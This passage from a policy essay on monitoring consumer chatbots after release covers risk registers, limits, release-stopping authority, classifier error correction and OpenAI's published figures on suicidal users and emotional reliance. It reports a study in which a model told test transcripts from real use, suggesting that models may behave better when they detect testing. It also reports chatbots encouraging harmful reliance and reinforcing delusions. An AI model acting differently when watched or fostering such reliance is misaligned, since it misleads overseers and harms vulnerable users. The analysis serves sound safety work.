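The plan should first identify the product's model, system prompt, memory and filters, each with a version number. Then it should describe the users. Describing the intended users is quicker than describing the actual ones, which takes research and may turn up unwelcome facts. "A general assistant for people aged 13 and over" is a weak description because it would be true whether the product had ten teenage users or half a million.

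The device regulations require makers of higher-risk devices to describe the people who use the device in their periodic reports, estimate how many there are and, where practicable, how often they use it. The invented developer would record its 5 million weekly users, the half million under 18, the main languages and the spread of hours per week. It would record the spread because an average would hide the few people who talk to the chatbot for six hours a night.

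The plan also has to describe what people do with the product. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, recommend mapping "critical user journeys". Each journey describes who the user is, what they want and the steps they take, and the set should include common kinds of misuse. One journey for the invented chatbot might follow a 15-year-old who opens it at seven in the evening for help with her algebra homework and is still using it at midnight to talk about her parents. Most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically, according to Ziosi and colleagues, so even a dozen journeys would be an improvement. Journeys cover only what somebody thought of, so the developer should compare them with actual use after the first month and add what it missed.

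### The risk register

Each entry in the register needs an owner, a measure, a limit and a planned response. Campos and colleagues would also record the level of risk before and after safeguards. They would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and the developer writes down why. The register will be long, and busy people may stop reading it. A reasonable compromise is to list everything but measure weekly only the entries that involve children or could involve death or serious injury.

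The framework's most useful idea is to measure each risk in two ways. A *key risk indicator* tracks the danger, and a *key control indicator* tracks how well the safeguards contain it. The developer sets their limits in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches one level, the control indicator must reach another. Each pair must keep risk within the *risk tolerance*, the level that the developer commits not to exceed. Once the developer has fixed any two of the three values (the two limits and the tolerance), the third follows.

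Take the roughly 7,500 users a week who, on OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT, might show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose the developer commits itself to giving no more than 75 of them a poor reply in any week. Counting one such conversation per person, the highest acceptable share of poor replies is

75 ÷ 7,500 = 1%.

If the number of suicidal users doubles to 15,000, the acceptable share falls to 0.5%. A developer that tracked only the share would see a steady 1% and miss that twice as many people were getting poor replies.

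Many companies would rather not write down a number as horrible as seventy-five. But as Campos and colleagues point out, a company that writes nothing down still has a risk tolerance, because its choice of safeguards implies one. Outsiders can't see it. In aviation, the regulator sets the figure at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Chatbots have no such figure, so the developer has to propose one and should consult clinicians and the public.

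The calculation limits the chatbot's behaviour but doesn't directly limit harm. For a cyberattack, Campos and colleagues propose that experts estimate the probability of each step between a model's abilities and the eventual damage. There is no comparable estimate of how often a poor reply to a suicidal user leads to an attempt. The developer should say so in the entry, so that no one assumes 75 poor replies mean 75 injuries or no injuries.

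Suppose the invented developer is about to release a new version. Complaints supported by transcripts have shown that the current version sometimes makes things worse for suicidal users, so this entry starts as an identified risk. The limits in the table are also invented, and a real developer would need its own data and clinical advice to set them.

| | Poor replies to suicidal users | Emotional reliance in teenagers | Users with psychotic illness |
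|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Identified risk | Potential risk | Missing information |
| Owner | Head of crisis safety | Head of child safety | Chief medical adviser |
| Risk indicator | Users per week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | Share of a teenage panel who say they turn to the chatbot instead of people | None yet |
| Control indicator | Share of conversations with a reply that clinicians judge poor | Share of replies to under-18s that encourage reliance | Scores in tests with simulated psychotic users |
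| Sample | 400 adult and 200 under-18 conversations a week | 2,000 teenagers a month; 1,000 replies a week | Study of 200 consenting adults over 12 weeks |
| Limit | 1% in either age group over four weeks, or less if the number of suicidal users rises | Panel share up two percentage points from the first survey, or 0.5% of replies over four weeks | No release that scores worse than the version before it |
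| Response | Within 24 hours, return to the previous version if it was safer; otherwise restrict the feature at fault | Owner investigates; written decision within 14 days | Study design within 60 days; results and a decision within 12 months |

If a clinician needs ten minutes per conversation, the suicide entry requires five full-time clinicians, because two independent readings of 600 conversations take 200 hours a week. A single reading would halve the hours, but Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. With only one reader, the developer couldn't tell whether the chatbot had become worse or the reader had become stricter.

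The limit could also distort the product. Rao and colleagues describe workshops in which participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people are under pressure to improve it. The easiest way to lower the share of poor replies might be to give every sad user a crisis-line number and end the conversation. The clinicians' written instructions should therefore define a brush-off as a poor reply.

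Teenagers' reliance on a chatbot is harmful when the chatbot displaces other people or daily life. The developer already has data on hours of use, but those hours don't measure displacement, because a teenager can spend them revising chemistry. The developer has to ask teenagers about it, with their parents' consent. The table uses a recruited panel because Rao and colleagues' participants expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The most withdrawn teenagers may still decline to join, so a reassuring result would deserve less trust than a worrying one.

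The psychosis entry concerns people who already have a psychotic illness. The possibility that a chatbot might trigger psychosis in someone without one is a separate, potential risk. Weilnhammer and colleagues' tests gave reason to think that safety might differ for people with a psychotic illness. But the tests used simulated users, who don't relapse or stop sleeping, so nobody can yet set a sensible limit on harm to real users.

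Developers often record such a gap as "further research is needed", which commits no one to doing the research. The table instead lists a study, a date and a decision. A study of two hundred people is too small to detect rare effects. If the chatbot caused a relapse in one such user in a thousand over twelve weeks, the study would probably include no such cases. It could detect common changes, such as changes in sleep or in how firmly people hold a delusion.

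### Data sources and groups

For each data source, the plan should state what it could reveal that the others would miss. Conversation logs are plentiful and cheap, so a team may rely on them too much. Rao and colleagues' participants mentioned this "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data already exist. Complaints can describe what happened after the user closed the app, but only some people complain, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues think complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own. The plan should describe these weaknesses, which a general statement such as "We draw on a wide range of signals" leaves out.

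Device makers must also collect public safety information about competitors' products because, as the MHRA explains, a problem in one device may have serious implications for similar ones. This practice would suit chatbots well, because if two companies license the same model, a fault that appears in one company's chatbot may well be present in the other's.

The developer also has to decide which groups to measure separately. If teenagers and adults had conversations about suicide at the same rate, a random sample of 600 would include about 60 with under-18s. At the 1% limit, those 60 would average less than one poor reply a week, so the developer would struggle to tell a good month from a bad one. The table therefore includes a separate quota of 200 conversations with under-18s.

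Quotas multiply quickly, though. Four age bands in ten languages make forty groups, and 200 conversations from each would come to 8,000 a week. The invented developer might instead keep the age quotas every week and examine two languages a month in rotation. It could then take up to five months to find a fault in a small language, but readers of the plan would be able to see this real drawback. They couldn't see it if the plan said only that "performance is consistent across user groups", without giving the size of each group.

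Measuring by age also requires knowing users' ages. Rao and colleagues write that current monitoring lacks information about who is using a system. Some children will claim to be adults, so the developer should explain in the plan how it estimates age and how often the estimate is wrong.

### Open-ended search

The developer can write down how much effort it will spend looking for unlisted harms, even though it can't know which ones it will find. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming before release, in which testers hunt for problems without a preset list of categories. Some of the testers should come from outside the company, and the developer should promise not to suppress their findings. After release, reviewers can read real conversations.

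Testers can find a fault before it hurts anyone, but they only pretend to be lonely or confused, and usually not for long. Reviewers of real conversations can see how the chatbot responds to people who really are lonely or confused, but only after those conversations have happened. The invented developer should do both, with perhaps 300 hours of outside testing before each major version in addition to the 500 random conversations a week it has already promised to read. The plan should include these figures, because a developer could write "We remain alert to emerging risks" even if its only monitoring were one employee with a news alert.

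### Limits

A limit can be a fixed level, a change from a starting point or a single event. A fixed level, such as 1% of conversations, is easy to check but somewhat arbitrary until good data support it. A change from a starting point works better for teenagers' reliance on the chatbot, because nobody knows what level is normal. However, if the product was already harmful at the first survey, the starting point includes that harm, and the limit won't detect it unless it grows. For some failures, such as giving a child instructions for suicide, one case is enough, and the developer shouldn't wait four weeks to calculate a percentage before acting.

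Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues oppose universal or arbitrary cutoffs and want clinical and development teams to set thresholds together for each application. They're right that a limit for a homework helper would make little sense for a therapy app, which is a reason to choose limits carefully. A developer can still write down a provisional limit before release, with a date for revising it, and should promise not to loosen it while the product is exceeding it. The plan should also name in advance, as device makers must, the statistical test for judging whether the data really show a breach.

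### Who can stop a release, and how fast

A plan should name the person who can stop a release, and a deputy for when that person is unavailable. A statement like "Our cross-functional safety team reviews all concerns" doesn't identify anyone who could be held responsible.

Choosing the person is harder. The head of the product knows it best but may be paid to make it grow. A committee has more expertise, but it takes time to convene, and each member can assume that someone else will object. Campos and colleagues propose making senior managers personally responsible for particular risks. A separate chief risk officer would advise and challenge them but not make the decisions, so that nobody reviews their own work. The board would oversee both.

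That division makes sense, but a risk officer who can only advise may be overruled every time in the week before a launch. Returning a chatbot to its previous version usually takes little time or effort, so it seems better to make a release easier to stop than to resume. In the invented company, either the risk's owner or the chief risk officer can stop a release, and both must agree in writing to resume it. This will cause some false alarms. It could also bring back an old fault, which is why the table makes a return conditional on the previous version being safer.

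Bad news also has to reach these people. Campos and colleagues warn that when managers have incentives to report good news, senior management may hear only a small fraction of what it needs to know about risk. So the reviewers who read conversations should be able to write directly to the board's risk committee.

The main choice in setting deadlines is when they begin. If they begin when the developer confirms a problem, a slow investigation can delay every later step. Counting from when somebody first notices the problem avoids this, but staff will spend time on reports that come to nothing. The invented developer counts its two-day and fourteen-day deadlines from the first notice, though its fourteen-day decision may be to keep investigating. Terms like "promptly" and "as soon as practicable" let the developer decide how long to take.

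Stopping can mean undoing an update, switching off one feature, closing the chatbot to one group or withdrawing it entirely. NIST suggests criteria for deactivation and a communication plan that covers the reasons, the alternatives and whom to contact. The communication plan matters more for chatbots than for most software because people have grieved for discontinued companion chatbots, and a sudden shutdown could hurt some of the users it was supposed to protect. The developer should write the message to users in advance, with a clinician's help.

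### Private data

Monitoring means that staff or software examine conversations people thought were private. The least intrusive option is to have a classifier scan them and show staff only totals. This works for listed harms, but staff who see only totals will have trouble recognising a new one. It is fairer to read only the conversations of users who have agreed to it, but those users may differ from everyone else. Having staff read a random sample finds the most harms but is also the most intrusive option.

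Removing names protects users less than people expect. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, timestamps and details of what someone did can be enough to identify them, and automatic detectors of personal information miss much of the sensitive material in sexual storytelling. The developer also can't delete everything that might identify a user, because it needs to link each person's conversations over weeks to detect harms that develop slowly.

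The invented developer could replace account names with codes and keep the key away from the reviewers. It could log every time someone opens a conversation, delete the reviewers' copies after 30 days unless an investigation or the law requires them, and keep the counts for ten years. It should tell users in the app, in plain words, that people may read a small sample of conversations. For the psychosis study it should recruit through clinics, because searching its logs for people who seem ill would mean guessing at their diagnoses without their consent. If the developer writes only "we handle data in accordance with our privacy policy" in its plan, it leaves all these choices to whoever is running the system.

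### Reports and reviews

Device makers must report a serious incident to the government within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if it involves a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, and within 2 days if it poses a serious threat to public health. An incident counts as serious if it might have led to death, even if nobody died. No law sets deadlines like these for most of the harms on the invented chatbot's register, but the developer could adopt the same ones voluntarily and send the reports to its board and to any regulator with a plausible interest.

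Whether to publish the findings is a harder choice. Publishing lets outsiders compare products, but a developer that searches hard will find more problems than one that barely looks, so its figures will look worse. The invented developer could make the comparison fairer by publishing, every three months, both the number of conversations read and the number of problems found. A promise to "share learnings where appropriate" would allow it to publish nothing.

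The plan needs review dates, perhaps one month after release and every quarter after that. Because a major update could arrive the day after a review, the developer should also list the changes that trigger a new one: a new model, a rewrite of the system prompt that alters the chatbot's tone, a new kind of memory, or a new language or age group. NIST suggests reassessing a rented model when a developer puts it to uses that the initial testing didn't cover. Users can also take the chatbot into untested uses without any update, so a marked change in what teenagers talk about should trigger a review too.

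A cautious developer may want to try an update on 1% of users first. For the invented chatbot, that is 50,000 people, of whom about 75 a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. At the 1% limit on poor replies, the developer would expect fewer than one a week, so two weeks without any would prove very little. A small trial limits how many people a bad update can reach, but it can't replace tests with simulated users before release or close monitoring afterwards.

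### What Google has published

The paper by Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues allows a comparison with a large developer. It covers AI for health, including chatbots that the public uses to check symptoms. It recommends that developers monitor proactively after release, look for changes in how people use the product, catch severe failures before they spread, and use what they learn in the next version, all of which belong in a good plan.

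The paper, however, gives no sample size, limit or deadline for monitoring, and it names nobody who could stop a release. It refers readers to a worked example of base-model testing in the safety report on Google's Gemini 4, but offers no comparable example for the period after release. Its sample criteria for safety include the severity of harm, missing warnings and bias, but not reliance that builds up over weeks. The criteria are only illustrative, but this omission matters because people may confide in a chatbot every night.

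The paper also divides responsibility in a way that doesn't quite work for a consumer chatbot. It assigns developers to track technical drift and stability, and "adopting organizations" to evaluate user safety and patterns of use in consumer products. A hospital that adopts a tool can do that evaluation, but when a company offers a chatbot directly to the public, there is no separate adopting organisation, so the developer has to do both jobs.

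The paper is a general framework, not a plan for one product, and Google may well have limits and named decision-makers in internal documents. Trade secrecy might justify keeping some of those details private, but it is a poor reason to withhold everything. A competitor would gain little from learning, for example, that Google reads 600 conversations a week or stops a release at 1%. Publishing such details would show parents and regulators whether anyone had set a limit.

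## Measure how often the listed harms occur

Each entry in the invented developer's risk register has a measure and a limit. To tell whether a harm is over its limit, the developer has to estimate its prevalence, meaning the share of replies, conversations or users affected over a stated period. The developer can only run tests until release, when it can also start sampling real conversations.

### What a clean test leaves open

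Suppose the developer runs 30,000 test conversations and finds no reply that encourages self-harm. The true rate might be zero, or the tests might have missed rare cases by chance. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible.

If each conversation has the same probability p of containing the fault, independently of the others, then the probability that all n conversations are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, a rate is implausible if a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time at that rate. The upper limit is therefore the value of p for which

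(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the 95% upper limit on an event's rate when the event never occurs in n independent trials.

If 30,000 test conversations are clean, the upper limit on the fault's rate is 1 in 10,000. The invented chatbot handles 20 million conversations a week, so the fault could still occur up to 2,000 times a week. To lower the limit to one case a week, the developer would need 60 million clean test conversations, as many as the chatbot handles in three weeks.

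Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the program grading the test catches every bad reply and that the trials are independent. If the program catches only three-quarters of bad replies, 30,000 conversations count as only 22,500, and the limit rises to about 2,700 cases a week. If the 30,000 conversations come from running 30 scripts a thousand times each, the developer learns a lot about those scripts but little about how the chatbot responds to other users.

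Targeted tests are more efficient. If none of 3,000 conversations with simulated suicidal users goes badly, the upper limit on the rate of bad conversations is 1 in 1,000 for that group. With about 7,500 suicidal users a week and one conversation each, that would be at most seven or eight bad conversations a week. But the estimate holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and developers can run such tests only for groups they already know to be at risk.

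OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Why test conversations are a poor sample of real ones

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the rate of a harm only among conversations like the ones tested, and developers rarely choose test conversations at random. They often pick hard cases because they can't compare models using a test that every model passes. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model gave an acceptable reply in 27% of test cases involving delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average use.

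A test can also make a chatbot look safer than it is if it leaves out the situations in which a new model fails, or if the model behaves better because it can tell that it is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a language model guess whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Those tests covered coding, mathematics and deception, and tests on these subjects often have an obvious exam format, so a test that uses a well-written simulated teenager might be harder to recognize.

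A developer therefore can't multiply a test's failure rate by 20 million. The result could be much too high or much too low, and the test alone won't show which.

### Forecasting from small tests and replayed conversations

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in their test samples. They used the fact that a chatbot's replies are partly random, so a prompt that gets a safe reply today might get a dangerous one once in a thousand attempts. They call the chance of a dangerous reply the prompt's elicitation probability. It is tiny for most prompts, and much of the danger comes from the few prompts for which it is largest.

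Their method estimates this probability for each prompt in a small test and takes the ten highest values. After a mathematical transformation, these values tend to fall on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers extend the line to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set. Using 900 prompts to forecast the highest value among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of their forecasts about misuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts of a similar kind, made from 30% of 7,725 harmful requests and checked on the other 70%.

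A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is rough, but it is more useful than a test that finds no harm and gets mistaken for proof of safety. The larger problem for a consumer chatbot is that Jones and colleagues assume the test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. They also studied single prompts, such as requests for help with dangerous chemicals, while a teenager can come to rely on a chatbot over two months without sending any unusually dangerous prompt.

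Williams and colleagues avoid much of the sampling problem by replaying real conversations. They take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will produce that fault. After release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way to check the forecast.

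They tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four releases. When the rate of a banned kind of content changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual tests on hard prompts were right in 7. But for the newest of the four models, GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same.

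It also missed a rise in replies that encourage emotional reliance. The rate was 12.6 per 100,000 with the earlier GPT-5.2. The researchers forecast a fall to 10.6, but the actual rate rose to 32.1, about two and a half times the earlier rate. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the live product, and say they have fixed some of these differences.

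Replay also can't show how a user would have responded to the new model, because the model writes only one reply. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of 1 million. For its first release, the invented developer has no earlier conversations to replay. It could start with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but the researchers' forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations.

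The developer should still replay conversations before each later update. It should treat a bad forecast as a reason to delay the release, and a good one as a reason to go ahead carefully and measure again.

### Measuring live conversations

Once people are using the chatbot, the developer can directly measure how often a harmful behaviour occurs. It defines the behaviour, draws a random sample, has a classifier label it, has experts check some of the labels, and corrects the estimate for the classifier's mistakes.

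The definition needs examples of what counts and what doesn't, because without them two careful readers could apply it and get very different rates. Akpinar and colleagues, for example, count a reply as claiming emotions if the chatbot writes "I miss you", but not if it writes "I'm happy to help". The developer also has to specify whether a rate is a share of replies, conversations or users, because these are different numbers.

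The sample should cover everyone, but this is often impossible. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they left out temporary chats and conversations with attached files. People may well choose a temporary chat when they are ashamed of what they want to write. If the invented developer makes similar exclusions, it should publish the share of traffic those exclusions remove.

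Classifiers make two kinds of mistake. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that 0.05% of the invented chatbot's conversations show some behaviour, and that the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. These sound like excellent figures. Each week, the classifier would produce the following results:

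| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,990 | 28,990 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 19,970,010 | 19,971,010 |
| Total | 10,000 | 19,990,000 | 20,000,000 |

Only 31% of the flagged conversations are harmful. The classifier wrongly flags just one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are nearly 20 million harmless conversations, so it produces nearly 20,000 false flags. If the developer reported the share of flagged conversations as the prevalence, its figure would be 0.145%, almost three times the true one.

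Its experts also couldn't check every flag. At ten minutes each, 28,990 conversations would keep about 120 people busy full time. OpenAI, a much larger company, seems to have the same problem. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that OpenAI has too few reviewers to keep up with the disturbing messages people send to ChatGPT. A sample of the flags is enough to measure prevalence, but helping the people in the unsampled conversations is a separate job.

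### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Flags come from true cases that the classifier catches and from harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. If π is the true prevalence and f is the share of conversations flagged, then

f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Solving for π gives

π = (f + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language models that grade other models' replies. In the example, f is 0.14495%, so the formula gives 0.04495% ÷ 0.899, which is the correct 0.05%.

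However, the developer never knows the specificity exactly. Suppose it assumes 99.85% when the true figure is 99.9%, an error of 0.05 percentage points. It would then expect more false flags than the total number of flags it sees, and the formula would give a prevalence slightly below zero, even though there are 10,000 real cases a week. If it assumed 99.95% instead, an equal error in the other direction, it would report about 21,000 cases, more than double the true number.

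To estimate specificity, the developer has experts label some conversations and compares their labels with the classifier's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include the uncertainty from these labels in the final estimate. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval slightly less than ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be fine for a benchmark on which a model gets 30% of the answers right, but it is about 200 times the harm's prevalence in this example.

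For a rare behaviour, nearly all the uncertainty in their formula comes from specificity. To estimate specificity to within 0.05 points, the hypothetical developer would need experts to spend about 2,500 hours labelling some 15,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting range would still include zero or come very close to it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Here the denominator is 0.899, which is large enough, but the estimate is still imprecise because the numerator is the difference between two tiny numbers of nearly the same size.

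It would be cheaper to have experts read a random sample of the flags. The same prevalence can be written as

π = f × share of flags that experts confirm ÷ sensitivity.

If experts read 1,000 flagged conversations and confirm 31%, the margin of error on that share is about three percentage points. The developer can then estimate that there are roughly 9,000 to 11,000 cases a week without knowing the specificity. The reading takes 170 hours instead of 2,500.

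The developer still needs to know the sensitivity, which is hard to measure. The 1,000 missed conversations are among almost 20 million unflagged ones, so an expert who read 5,000 of those at random would probably find none. The developer can look for missed cases by lowering the classifier's threshold, or by running the classifier on conversations that users have complained about. Cases found in these ways may be easier to recognise than the rest, which would make the sensitivity look higher than it is.

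*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. With sensitivity that low, the paper argues, a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true rate of defects. As a rough illustration, it calculates that if such a checker reported a defect in 10% of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%.

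Missed cases also matter to the people in them. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) reported on failures in a system meant to warn parents. Whatever the cause of those failures, a company can't warn a parent about a conversation its classifier missed.

### OpenAI's figures on distress and reliance

The best-known prevalence figures for a consumer chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and how ChatGPT should respond, and outside mental health experts reviewed them. The company then estimated how often the signs appeared and how much an update on 3 October had improved the replies.

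| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| People, if ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with the August version | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard cases, judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
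| Automated score on hard cases, August version and October version | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

The top half of the table counts possible signs of trouble in what users wrote, not bad replies from ChatGPT. One person can appear in more than one column. The share of messages about suicide includes implicit signs, but the share of users does not, so the two aren't directly comparable.

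OpenAI calls these figures an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. In a footnote, it explains that catching enough of the rare true cases means tolerating some false positives, as in screening for a rare disease. It gives no sensitivity, specificity or margin of error for the shares. A share as small as 0.01% is especially hard to measure accurately. If it is the share of messages that a classifier flagged, the classifier wrongly flags at most one harmless message in 10,000. If OpenAI corrected the figure for false flags, a small error in the correction could have changed it greatly. Outsiders can't tell which OpenAI did, so the figures are best read as a rough indication of scale.

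Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is well above the 50% expected from coin tosses, but they still disagreed about roughly one hard reply in four. Sensitivity and specificity both depend on knowing the right answer, and for many of these replies there may be no settled one.

The invented developer has the same problem with its limit of 1% for poor replies to suicidal users. If two clinicians read each conversation, the developer has to decide in advance whether a reply counts as poor when either clinician objects or only when both do. Counting replies that either clinician objects to is more cautious and will give a higher figure. The developer could publish both counts so that readers can see how much the choice changes the result.

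The improvements are hard to compare because the clinicians judged the new model against GPT-4o, while the automated scores are relative to the August version of GPT-5. The reductions in real use also come without a starting rate. A 65% reduction could mean a drop from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%, and these would leave very different numbers of people with a bad reply.

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, has warned more generally that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes his warning and points out that the subtitle of OpenAI's post announces the 65–80% reduction. Platformer's article on the same post, *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, led instead with the millions of people who each week send messages suggesting emotional dependence or plans for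 self-harm.

Adler's point is a good reason to want outside checks, though OpenAI has also published unfavorable results about its own models. Two weeks later, its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported that both new models did slightly worse than their predecessors on OpenAI's hard tests of emotional reliance.

That document also shows why a developer needs live measurements as well as tests. Before the full release, OpenAI gave the new models to some users and measured the replies. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the tests showed slightly more replies that encouraged reliance, while the live figures showed fewer, with high statistical confidence. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests mostly use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already given bad replies. A model could get better for most people and worse for the few in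 the most serious trouble. OpenAI reported low statistical confidence in most of the other live results, because bad replies are rare and the trial was small.

### Figures from 2026

Williams and colleagues supply what the October post left out, which is how often ChatGPT itself behaves badly in real use. From about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, they estimate these rates per 100,000 replies:

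| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging harmful reliance on the chatbot | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rate of 3.7 unsafe replies about self-harm per 100,000 is based on only about 26 cases, and the GPT-5.2 rate on about ten, so the apparent improvement could easily be due to chance. The increase in replies that encourage reliance, from about 25 in a sample of 200,000 to about 225 in 700,000, is much too large to be due to chance.

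The new model may not have caused the whole increase. The researchers found that rates often varied more from week to week with the same model than between models, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the system prompt or people were using the chatbot differently. These are also raw results from an automated grader, without the correction described above. But the same grader applied the same definition both times, so the increase is worth investigating even if the exact level is wrong.

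OpenAI's later announcements are less useful for this purpose because they give comparisons rather than rates. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as responding more safely than an earlier model to challenging requests taken from real use.

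The March figures show a weakness in the invented developer's plan. Its register sets a limit of 0.5% for the share of replies to under-18s that encourage reliance, and the developer samples 1,000 replies to under-18s a week. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 0.032%. If the invented chatbot had a similar rate, the developer would find one or two cases in four weeks, and it could miss an increase as large as the one at OpenAI while staying well below its limit.

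A better plan would run a classifier each week on 100,000 replies to under-18s. That sample would contain about 13 true cases at GPT-5.2's rate and about 32 at GPT-5.4's. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would add around 100 false flags, and experts could read every flagged reply in about 20 hours. Once the developer has a few weeks of data, it should also use them to replace the 0.5% limit with a much lower one.

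### Replies, conversations and months of use

Even when the rate per reply is low, a heavy user can be quite likely to get a bad reply. At 32.1 per 100,000 replies, someone who receives ten replies has a 0.3% chance of getting at least one that encourages reliance, and someone who receives 2,000 over two months has a 47% chance, if the bad replies are spread evenly.

Bad replies probably aren't spread evenly across users, given the clusters of flags that Akpinar and colleagues found in their November 2026 study. The rate per reply would be the same whether a thousand users each received one flagged reply or twenty users each received fifty, but the second case is surely more worrying.

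How the researchers built their detector limits what it can measure. They had a language model write prompts designed to provoke each of the eight behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming emotions or presenting itself as better than human company. Three chatbots replied to each set of prompts, producing 47,062 replies. A language model then labelled every reply for every behaviour, voting three times. One human annotator checked 644 selected replies and agreed with 92.4% of the labels.

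When the behaviours are rare, you can save a lot of money by screening replies with a cheap classifier before a language model judges them. On a sample from WildChat, this cut the number of judgements by 97%.

The detector's accuracy varied between sets of conversations. On the researchers' own test data, 86% of its flags were correct. That share was about 97% on public excerpts from delusion-linked chats and about 76%, with a wide margin of error, on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Role-play caused particular trouble in the Replika conversations. The language model on its own flagged 27% of Replika's replies as claims to have a physical body, and most of those replies contained stage directions between asterisks, which people use when acting out a scene. The hypothetical developer would have to measure accuracy again on its own users' conversations, and separately for users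 who role-play.

The study doesn't estimate how common the behaviours are among ordinary users. The human annotator checked flagged replies from real conversations but not a random sample of unflagged ones, so nobody knows how many cases the detector missed. In WildChat, the two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the language model alone flagged 0.4%, even though the detector is supposed to flag a reply only if the language model agrees. Until someone explains this discrepancy, neither figure is a reliable estimate of prevalence.

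The study also does not show that the behaviours are linked to harm. The clustering comes from conversations that researchers had collected because they involved delusions, and the study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well. Long runs of flags may be common among people who are enjoying a piece of fiction and come to no harm.

Scoring whole conversations would catch some harms that scoring single replies misses, such as a chatbot gradually ceasing to suggest that a user talk to her friends. It is harder to do well because graders have to read far more text and experts have more to disagree about. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts. This is good evidence that single replies are enough to predict the rate of bad replies, but it has little bearing on how a person changes over many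 conversations.

Some patterns appear only across separate conversations. OpenAI acknowledged this in May 2026, when it described "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones. It keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which so far are suicide, self-harm and harm to others. The summaries help the chatbot respond to an individual user, but they don't measure how many users are getting worse.

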